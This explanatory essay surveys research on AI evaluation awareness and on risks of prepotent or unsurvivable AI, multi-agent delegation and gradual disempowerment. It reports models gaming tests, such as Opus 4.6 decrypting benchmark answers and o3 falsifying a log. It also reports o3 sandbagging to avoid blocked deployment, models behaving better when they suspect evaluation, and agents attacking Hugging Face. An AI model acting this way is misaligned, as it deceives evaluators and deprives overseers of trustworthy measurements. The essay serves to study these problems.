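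Newer models show more evaluation awareness. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw its highest rate yet in Meta's Muse Spark. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations designed to tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Opus 4.6 recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The test measures how well models find obscure facts on the web, and a high score obtained by decryption is little evidence of that ability.

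Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, with tools that read their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These are shares of test transcripts scored by another AI model, so they are only as reliable as its scoring, and cheema finds Anthropic's wording so confusing that even the prevalence is unclear.

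Reading a model's internal states is worthwhile because the model may recognize a test without writing that it has done so. In one test from OpenAI's study of o3, the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying a log of measurements. Between the end of capability training and release, the rate of misbehavior on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs in which the model reasoned about hidden graders or monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to leave its reasoning about graders unwritten.

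### What recognition does to behavior

The usual worry about models recognizing a test is that they then behave better, and there is some evidence that they do. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, against one kind of covert misbehavior, then measured them on 26 tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Over the same training, the share of runs in which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Apollo believes that part of the improvement probably came from this greater awareness. That part might disappear in real use, so its size matters a great deal to anyone relying on the result.

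*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that directly tested whether a model cheats less when told it is being evaluated. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in 7% when a line added at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers one change to one environment, which peralice picked as the most telling. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as bait.

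OpenAI has found the opposite pattern in its own products. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models respected warnings they came across while working, both in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models said in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

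This seems to have happened because many of the models misread the purpose of the test. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Ignoring the instructions is the right response to such an attack but the wrong response to a genuine warning. Runs in which the model guessed the true purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it suspected an injection test. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, their behaviour didn't change significantly. Telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it.

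This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. If so, a model's guess about what the tester wants matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. The evidence for this is still thin, because Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

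OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published a month later, on December 3, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers search for bad behavior. According to Infobae's summary, OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Models can recognize even tests built from real conversations if the simulated tools make mistakes. This problem also affects Deployment Simulation, although OpenAI considers tests based on real usage less vulnerable to it.

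OpenAI accepts that evaluation awareness could lead it to either overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. This is harder to correct than a consistent bias. If models always scored 20 points better for behavior in tests than in real use, a developer could subtract 20 points. When the error can go either way, the developer first has to find its direction for each test and each model. Cheema makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which reports how common evaluation awareness is but says little or nothing about how much it changes behavior, or in which direction.

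A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for tests of dangerous abilities as well as tests of conduct. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to thresholds that rely on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that recognizes such a test could "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic adds that its models may be recognizing tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

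In one test, final versions of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs after learning that a high score would block their deployment, according to an OpenAI study. The rate was 1.7% before the later stages of training, which included the alignment training.

### A game world as a test

In 2022, before most of these measurements existed, Critch and Nick Hay's start-up, Encultured AI, planned to build an online video game where researchers could release experimental AI systems among human players, who would know about the experiments. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* (2022) explains that researchers would be able to study familiar subjects such as truthfulness, and also some that work on existential safety had largely ignored, including whether an AI system can respect boundaries, look after soft-bodied creatures and fit into a culture. The company thought that AI systems should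 face simulations of simplified human-like cultures as well as simulations of autonomous agents.

The founders reasoned that if a new AI system ruined the game for everyone, by wrecking things or spoiling the culture among the players, it probably should not act autonomously in the real world either. This reasoning applies only to systems that fail the test, so it does not show that a system everybody enjoys playing with is safe to release.

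A game like that helps with the first two premises, because thousands of players produce many trials and do things that no test designer would think of. It helps much less with the third. One reader objected at the time that once a system realizes it is in a game, its behaviour there may have nothing to do with its behaviour elsewhere, and that members of the public would make no effort to hide the game from it.

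Failing a sandbox test can be much stronger evidence of danger than passing is of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of systems are dangerous. Safe systems pass the test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 80% of the time because they usually recognize that they are being tested. A system that fails then has a 31% chance of being dangerous, while one that passes still has an 8.6% chance. Repeating the test adds little if the dangerous systems pass for the same reason each time.

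Passing is weak evidence of safety in this example because dangerous systems pass 80% of the time. It would be much stronger evidence if they usually failed. Failing is good evidence of danger only if safe systems rarely fail, and Hsu and Arnesen's results make that harder to assume. Their models did worse in the test than in real use, partly because they misunderstood what the test was measuring. If safe systems also failed 20% of the time, a failure would be no evidence of danger.

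There is still a case for holding back a system that fails in a sandbox. If the system is actually safe, holding it back causes a delay, during which its developers can find out why it failed. That is much less serious than releasing a dangerous system, which could cause irreversible harm. Encultured made little use of its version of this approach, and by about 2024 it seems to have dropped the game and moved into health care.

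## When a deployed system's effects become an existential matter

Developers test a model, but the harm it does often depends on what people do with its output. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, people can't meaningfully ask whether an AI system is safe without specifying where and how it will be used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful link or file. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The same words are ordinary office work if the attachment is a real form, but part of an attack if it is malicious software. The model that wrote them had no access to the attachment, so the only way to make it refuse every phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would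 rather put the defenses where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Wybitul (2025) thinks most requests to AI models fall into a similar grey zone, where the same answer may be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make exceptions for a few kinds of output that are wrong regardless of how they are used, such as sexual images of children.

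One objection is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited bioweapons as an example against this view, because the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. That example is now less convincing. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all since said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make bioweapons. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for hard limits that hold even when someone deliberately tries to get round them. Developers could impose some of these limits on the model itself, by filtering its training data or altering the model after training.

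But the four companies rely on safeguards that are mostly outside the model. They use classifiers, programs that block dangerous outputs, and try to stop extremists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. By their own account, then, these models are acceptable only in a controlled setting. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the model and run it without the classifiers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects models with published weights to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Because anyone can run such a model anywhere, its developer can assess little beyond its capabilities before release.

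*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting. This seems right.

A deployed system's effects become an existential matter when they are large enough to threaten everyone and people can no longer change the setting in which the system operates. After most harms, people can still do so, for example by blocking a phishing site or withdrawing a product.

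### Transformative, prepotent, unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger describe this loss of control with three categories, each contained in the one before. Transformative AI, a term they take from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Prepotent AI does this in a way that humans cannot stop. Unsurvivable AI creates conditions that the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger mostly call the last category "misaligned prepotent AI", but Critch has said he prefers "unsurvivable" because treating extinction as the threshold for misalignment is a value judgment.

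Prepotence therefore has two conditions, scale and unstoppability. A transformation is unstoppable if no group of humans alive at the time could end it, even if they all suddenly agreed that it should stop. Changing its form doesn't count as stopping it. The clause about agreement excludes any technology that continues only because some people want it to.

Critch gave two examples in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. An AI system that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that every roof has them, might end the use of fossil fuels and upset relations between states. The system would be transformative, but people could stop it by not answering the door. The second example is electricity, which Critch thinks humanity could probably give up if everyone decided to, but only with great difficulty.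 He sees this kind of dependence as a major way for AI to become prepotent.

On the web page for Critch and Krueger's report, Critch defines prepotent AI more loosely than the report does, as AI that is "impossible or very difficult" to turn off. The difference matters if people could switch a system off only by letting two billion people starve. Under the report's strict definition, that system isn't prepotent, because people can still stop it. The looser wording probably better reflects how governments would behave, since hardly any would choose the famine, but it doesn't specify how difficult turning the system off must be.

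Critch and Krueger list three capabilities that might each be enough to make AI prepotent:

- **Technological autonomy** is the ability to outdo the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals, all working together, at new research and engineering. A system with this ability could build other prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until humans could no more resist it than other animals can resist human industry. Critch imagines factories that build more factories and defend themselves with nuclear weapons.
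- **Fast replication** means copying itself and using up the Earth's resources before people can intervene. A virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than the animal in any general sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. Critch finds this route less plausible than technological autonomy.
- **Social acumen** is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch imagines a system that wins public office and brokers deals between countries. Whenever people try to unite against it, it divides them again with threats and offers.

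These capabilities were chosen to show that AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, so that nobody waits for superintelligence before acting. The virus supports this well, but technological autonomy does so less well, because a system that could outdo all the world's top scientists together would be superintelligent in at least one very important field.

### Crossing a threshold after release

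A deployment event, in Critch and Krueger's sense, occurs when someone deploys a system that is already past one of the thresholds, or when a system already in use crosses one. They count both because the resulting loss of control may be much the same.

A deployed system might become prepotent by gaining a new ability. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A releases a powerful system for managing machine-learning work, but the system lacks one key cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system.

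A system can also become prepotent without any change to its software if humanity gets weaker, because prepotence depends on both the technology and people's ability to stop it. For example, a war could destroy the resources or cooperation that people would have needed to stop the system.

Approval at release therefore can't settle whether a system is safe, however good the tests were. Someone has to keep monitoring both the system and the world's ability to do without it. Critch and Krueger point out that developers may learn too little about what their system does after release, fail to pay attention, or have all the facts and not understand what they imply. Selecting systems before release can also mislead developers. If they reject every system that shows a dangerous ability, the remaining systems will include any whose dangerous abilities went undetected, even if no system tried to hide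 them.

Suppose a company releases software that designs and runs mines and factories. At release, it manages forty plants, the staff at each plant can switch it off, and regulators reasonably approve it.

Twenty years later the software runs most of the world's heavy industry and has become transformative, changing daily life as much as the industrial revolution did. People can still close plants, limit new ones or return to manual operation. Returning to manual operation would be slow and expensive, and it gets more expensive every year as the engineers who know how to run plants by hand retire.

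By year 35 the plants mine their own materials, repair one another and reroute power when a line goes down. Every government agrees to shut them down, but the attempt fails because the plants rebuild faster than crews can take them apart. The software is now prepotent, though people may still be able to influence what it does. If it accepts instructions about which fuels to burn and where to build, people might keep the Earth habitable indefinitely.

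They don't manage it. In year 60, waste gases start a change in the atmosphere that will eventually make the air unbreathable everywhere, and nobody can halt the change or live through it. The software is now unsurvivable, even though everyone feels well, people can still look after one another, and the last person may not die for another century.

The company released nothing new in any of those three years, and the regulators may have been right about the forty plants. The last chance to stop the software came just before it became prepotent, when the air was still fine. After that, survival depended on the influence people still had over it. If the company had released a system that was unsurvivable from the start, all three events would have happened at once, and people would not have had decades between them to act.

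### The human fragility argument

Nothing in the definition of prepotence requires the changes to be bad. Critch describes a benign version that builds infrastructure for everybody's health and education and looks after people for ever. He knows many people who think the best thing for humanity would be a machine that controls the Earth and protects humans from themselves. He considers this a very dangerous thing to aim for, because of what he and Krueger call the Human Fragility Argument:

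1. Most possible future states of the Earth are ones that humans could not survive.
2. Prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and humans could not stop or reverse the change.
3. So if nobody made any effort to make a prepotent system safe, deploying it would probably lead to a state that humans could not survive.

The case for the first premise is that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Critch compares possible states of the Earth to planets, most of which would kill a human. He adds that a large enough increase in the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill everyone.

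Critch and Krueger also point out that the failure of a single condition humans need to survive is enough to cause extinction. If humans depended on 20 conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 64%. These numbers are illustrative, and the failures would probably not be independent. A system designed to keep people alive would tend to protect all 20 conditions, but one designed without considering them might not protect any.

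The conclusion follows from the two premises only if the state the AI produces is something like a random draw from all possible states, and nobody builds AI by drawing at random. Similarly, most bridges stand even though most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would collapse.

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this kind of step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The argument they address is a different one, which holds that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more of the possible systems are schemers. To show what is wrong with it, they use the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other sums. Someone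 counting functions would expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice such networks learn to add. Training strongly favors functions that add correctly, even though they are extremely rare among the possibilities.

The word "most" is also a problem, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and you draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until someone specifies how to draw the chord. It is one in three if you choose the endpoints at random, one in two if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and one in four if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

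The share of possible states of the Earth that are survivable depends on what you vary. Nearly all possible compositions of the atmosphere would be deadly, but with the atmosphere unchanged, many arrangements of roads, farms and forests would be survivable. Critch's examples come from chemistry, which favors his conclusion. Chemistry is a reasonable choice for a technology that mines and manufactures on a global scale, but the argument then depends on what that technology would do to the air and water, and counting possible states adds little.

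One reply is that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting, so counting still provides some evidence. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts this up to a point, but gives such evidence less weight the further the counting is from how people train AI. In the paper's analogy from biology, hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that could produce a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution selects for them.

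Critch and Krueger concede much of this. They limit their claim to a system that nobody has tried to make safe, and compare it with an "arbitrarily generated planet". For real systems, they say, the danger depends on the distribution the system comes from, which depends on how much collective effort people put into safety. They don't estimate how much effort would be enough. Since nearly every developer makes some effort, if only to protect its customers' lives, their conclusion applies to few systems that anyone is likely to build. In the interview Critch goes further, saying that almost all the prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable. He thinks people who find the problem easy are confused, though he allows that he may be confused instead.

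The argument can also be made without counting. Developers and customers are fairly good at correcting faults they notice in time, which is why training works for addition, where anyone can check the answer. They are much worse at correcting side effects that build up slowly while the product remains useful, as carbon dioxide has done. Once a system is prepotent, people can no longer stop the process behind a harmful trend, so a trend they failed to notice beforehand may continue until it kills them. Critch makes a similar point by comparing the Earth's physical conditions to knobs. People don't set the knobs perfectly now, but they can still turn one back when it starts to go wrong.

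This also answers the objection that humans have survived their own transformation of the Earth, which is the standard for prepotence. Humans depended on the air and water they were changing, and they could change course when either made them ill. A prepotent system might need neither air nor water, and people could not make it change course.

The revised argument gives a good reason to avoid prepotent AI, but it doesn't show that extinction would be the most likely result. The likelihood of extinction depends on how well people can find slow, dangerous side effects in advance, and on how much influence they keep afterwards. Critch and Krueger mention two bodies of research with opposing implications. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Studies of highly reliable organizations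 suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident.

But decades are too short for this purpose, because a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely. An organization with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without one, but only a 37% chance over 1,000 years. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take such a risk instead of building highly beneficial AI that people can still stop. Critch himself thinks nobody should ever make prepotent AI.

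### What it means to bring about an outcome

The definition of unsurvivable AI depends on what a system would "bring about", and Critch and Krueger deliberately leave the meaning of this phrase open. They consider a case in which System A builds System B, and System B makes the Earth uninhabitable. If only System B counts as having brought this about, a developer could comply with a ban on unsurvivable AI by having its own system build the dangerous one. If everything in the chain of causes counts, then the first electronic computers would also count as having brought it about.

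Their examples suggest a fairly broad reading. They say that a system can become unsurvivable purely because humanity has become more vulnerable, so a war could turn the factory software into unsurvivable AI without any change to its code. But they exclude cases where humanity could have prevented its own extinction at every stage and never did.

One could say that a system brings about unsurvivable conditions if they would not have arisen without it. This test handles the case of the two systems well, because System A counts if System B would not have existed without System A. It works badly when several causes are each sufficient, and Critch and Krueger expect any powerful system to attract imitators quickly. If ten companies each deployed a system that was enough by itself to make the Earth uninhabitable, each could truthfully say that its system made no difference, because the other nine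 would have killed everyone anyway.

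## Many systems and many people: whether one safe system is enough

An AI system can also contribute to a disaster that no system would have caused alone, as the grain-trading agents did, so approving each system separately may not be enough.

### Four forms of delegation

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more systems. They distinguish four forms by counting first the people and then the systems:

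| Form | Illustration | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A radiologist uses one program to read scans | The program may not do what she wants |
| Single/multi | A company runs a thousand coding agents | The agents may affect one another in ways the company didn't intend |
| Multi/single | A city's residents share one system that sets the traffic lights | The residents disagree about what it should do |
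| Multi/multi | Rival airlines each run a system that sets fares | Nobody controls what the systems do together |

An institution can also count as a "single" person if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open how united it must be. If a company's directors and chief executive want different things from the same system, the company is arguably two stakeholders.

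Critch and Krueger think people need three abilities to delegate successfully to AI systems. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying what it should do. Control means being able to keep or regain command of the situation, especially when comprehension and instruction fail. In a market, every owner may have all three abilities over their own system while nobody has any of them over the market as a whole. Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example of a machine that already has no owner who could switch it off.

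Running more AI systems can cause more problems even when one company owns them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which had meant to keep them apart.

### Why one system soon becomes many

Suppose a company builds a powerful system that does exactly what the company wants. Outsiders will want some control over it, because so much depends on how the company uses it. The people who built it may disagree about what to do next, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do have a reason to build their own.

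Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it, for others to copy it, or both. They call this the multiplicity thesis. AI has developed much as the thesis predicts. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was grading nine companies, several of which publish model weights that anyone can download.

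But the thesis is about incentives, and a developer can resist them. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking in July. If one developer got far ahead and kept its best system private, multiplicity might not arise for some time. Critch expects powerful aligned systems to spread widely but acknowledges that he could be wrong.

### Critch's argument that alignment is not enough

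Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, draws out what multiplicity means for alignment. About half his motivation for writing was a concern that alignment research, which usually deals with one person and one system, will not secure existential safety. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once developers can make transformative AI that does what its user wants, economic, social and political pressure will lead them to sell it.
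2. Many people and institutions will therefore have such systems.
3. Unless people work very hard to keep society simple enough to follow, all these systems acting for different users will make the world much harder to understand.
4. Events will then move too fast for people to monitor, so people will need algorithms to hold the combined behavior of other algorithms to account.
5. Neither the law nor computer science is ready to provide this.
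6. So aligning each system with its user does not by itself keep humanity safe.

Critch thinks present legal norms are much better than the replacements computer scientists tend to propose, but he doubts present norms could keep the world economy stable if everyone had powerful aligned AI.

One of his reasons concerns externalities, the harms that a transaction does to people outside it. Critch observes that legal systems are better at punishing harm by a single party than harm that several parties cause together. He thinks this reflects more than how people happened to write the laws, because two systems that have to deal with each other face a more complicated task than one working alone, which leaves them less capacity for considering bystanders.

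Critch also makes the stronger claim that progress in alignment is generally unhelpful to existential safety, apart from what researchers learn by doing it. He argues that companies can sell aligned systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He rated research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and research on holding machine learning systems accountable 8.

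### A fishery in which every system obeys

Suppose a hundred companies fish the same sea, each with an AI system running its boats. Every system does what its owner wants, which is to make as much money as the law allows, and the law doesn't limit catches. The sea replaces 100 units of fish a year, or one per company, and each unit earns a company $1 million. There is also a reserve of 500 units, and once the companies use it up, the stock collapses for good.

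If every company takes one unit a year, each earns $1 million a year indefinitely. If every company takes 1.5 units, together they use up 50 units of the reserve each year. The fish are gone after ten years, and each company has earned $15 million. An owner who hopes to stay in business for thirty years would earn twice as much if every company took only one unit a year.

But no owner can decide for everyone. A company that holds back alone gives up $500,000 a year, or $5 million over the decade. The reserve then shrinks by 49.5 units a year instead of 50, which delays the collapse by about five weeks and earns the company only about $100,000 in return. Each system therefore takes 1.5 units and can honestly tell its owner why. After ten years the fish are gone, and the owners and coastal towns have both lost what they depended on, although every system was aligned with its owner throughout.

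People have ruined fisheries without AI, but AI might make it happen faster. If better systems let each company take two units, the reserve would last five years instead of ten. Losing a fishery is far from an existential catastrophe. The same pattern could become one only if the companies were using up something everyone needs, such as breathable air, and people were unable to stop them.

Critch and Krueger describe how a machine economy as a whole could become prepotent, or beyond human power to stop, without anyone deciding to build a prepotent system. People set up companies that run without human staff, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Similar companies later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply one another. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing to offer in trade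 and so no leverage. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with making this argument in 1951.

### Could people with aligned assistants simply cooperate?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned Critch's argument in the comments on the 2020 post. He pointed out that firms and governments can use aligned AI just as individuals can, and that systems representing different people can take part in markets and democracies. Society would then already have ways to get from one person with one system to many people with many systems. If the world became too complicated for people to follow, they could ask their systems to explain it, which is again a problem of aligning one system with one person.

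Christiano agreed that the legal system might not be up to the challenge. He thought the remedy was to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at the tasks that help guide society, such as negotiating and drafting agreements. He didn't think computer scientists were the best people for this work.

Aligned systems could show the fishery's owners that a limit of one unit each would double their earnings over thirty years, draft the agreement, and count every catch. Enforcing the limit would be harder. If 99 companies kept to it and one took 1.5 units, the cheat would gain $500,000 a year and the reserve would still last a thousand years. Every owner therefore has a reason to sign and then cheat, unless somebody can punish cheating. A government can usually do that within its own country, but no authority can reliably do it between powerful countries.

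Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society better able to survive, and might hasten its destruction. He wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, meaning that other people can see what the systems are doing and that it is fair and beneficial. He thinks this is necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%. He attributed the largest share of the risk to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

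Others in the discussion weighed the risks differently. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had estimated a 10% chance of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if people concerned about the long term did nothing extra. He was much more optimistic than Critch that society would manage the governance problems by default. Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of the size of the various risks, and this seems right. None of them denied that a world of aligned systems could still go badly.

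Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, suggested that the answer may depend partly on how much more capability a bigger budget buys. If it buys little, ordinary people's assistants could together match those of companies and governments. If it buys a lot, companies and governments could use their money to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant, even if every assistant remained loyal to its user. Christiano's markets and democracies would work much better in the first case.

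Critch seems right that alignment is insufficient, as the fishery shows. His claim that alignment research is generally unhelpful is much weaker. The fishing agreement depends on systems that count catches honestly, and a treaty on AI would probably depend on similar systems. Daniel Filan, another commenter, argued that if powerful systems are hard to align and failures could be catastrophic, then alignment is necessary but not sufficient for existential safety. Nisan, also a commenter, added that better alignment techniques might strengthen the public's case for demanding that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants. These benefits must be weighed against the lost time that worries Critch, but nobody in the exchange measured either.

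### What past coordination shows

Critch and Krueger offer historical evidence on both sides. As grounds for optimism, they cite the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals called CFCs. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy that created and governs the internet's basic protocols.

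As grounds for pessimism, they cite the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing traders' use of automated systems caused the US stock market to plunge suddenly. They also cite the First World War, in which military leaders were slow to adapt their tactics to machine guns and mustard gas, with terrible results.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for Christiano's side, because it shows that countries can restrict a profitable product for everyone's sake. It took 14 years, which was quick for a treaty but would have been four years too late for the fishery. Internet protocols are an easier case, since a company that refuses to use the common standard mostly harms itself. The flash crash fits Critch's concern quite closely, because it came from the interaction of many systems, but prices soon recovered most of their losses. The war is a poor match for that concern, because governments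 chose to fight it.

Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster. Diplomats who thought that fast might negotiate a treaty in five days that would otherwise take 14 years. The speedup becomes dangerous if polluting industries accelerate more than diplomacy does, or if the sudden change tempts people to seize power. Critch and Krueger don't predict which will happen, but they recommend working out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers.

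### Catastrophes that build up

A fishery may collapse in a particular year, but most of the damage happens before that. Philosophers disagree about whether such a slow process can count as an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and writes that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and proposes an alternative. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse.

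Suppose a major shock, such as a financial crisis, has a 0.1% chance of bringing society down, and ten successive disruptions from AI each multiply that chance by 1.5. None adds more than two percentage points, and the early ones add almost nothing, but after all ten the chance is nearly 6%. The numbers are invented, but people could similarly judge every disruption tolerable and still end up in serious danger.

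Defenders of the decisive view could keep their definition by treating the trigger as the decisive event and everything before it as preparation. But this would be a poor guide to prevention, because the next financial crisis is hard to prevent and the ten disruptions might not be. Kasirzadeh also hopes to reconcile researchers who study extinction with those who study present harms. If she is right, some present harms matter for existential safety because they weaken society's resilience, even though none is existential by itself.

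### Institutions that no longer need people

Human influence could also fade away without any collapse. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. As Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes their account, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than human experts in one area after another. The argument can be set out in five steps:

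1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI will come to do most of this better or more cheaply, and competition will push institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend in the others.
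5. So people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If it instead got 90% of its revenue from taxing data centers, and used AI systems as its clerks, police and soldiers, it could neglect its citizens without losing much money, and a general strike would barely affect it. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, since several are rich, undemocratic and not very dependent on taxing their people. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

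Aligning the government's systems would not clearly help. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, they might keep the government running smoothly on a course that no official or voter could change. Even citizens with perfectly loyal assistants of their own might have little bargaining power.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, adds an intermediate stage. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams' work departs from the values people would have expressed working alone, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, a growing share of important work will depart from those values. The study does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself.

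*The enrichment paradox* (2026) mathematically models a related process, the loss of human skill. In the model, people stay capable until AI capability reaches about 0.85, then abruptly become dependent on it. Once their skill is close to zero, recovery takes longer than institutions usually plan for. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability, and occasional AI failures also help by giving people practice.

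The paper cites a finding that endoscopists who had used AI assistance for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, once they lost the assistance. This is evidence that skills can fade quickly, but not that the loss is permanent or that a threshold exists at 0.85. The model also concerns skill rather than power. Being highly skilled doesn't guarantee people a say in their government, and a retired population might still control its government despite having few skills.

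### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Owning the machines would protect people only while a state enforces their ownership, and the state is one of the institutions in doubt. With that enforcement, people could live on the profits and have good AI advisers invest for them. But someone who loses their savings today can usually go on earning wages, while someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on. People could also vote for taxes on AI companies, but formal authority can outlast real power. The British King, for example, has very little say in how the government spends the taxes it collects in his name.

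The British monarchy is an awkward example for the theory, though, because kings lost their power quickly enough to notice. Charles I fought a civil war over it and Parliament's side beheaded him, and a revolution drove out James II. If losing power usually involves that much open conflict, people should get plenty of warning.

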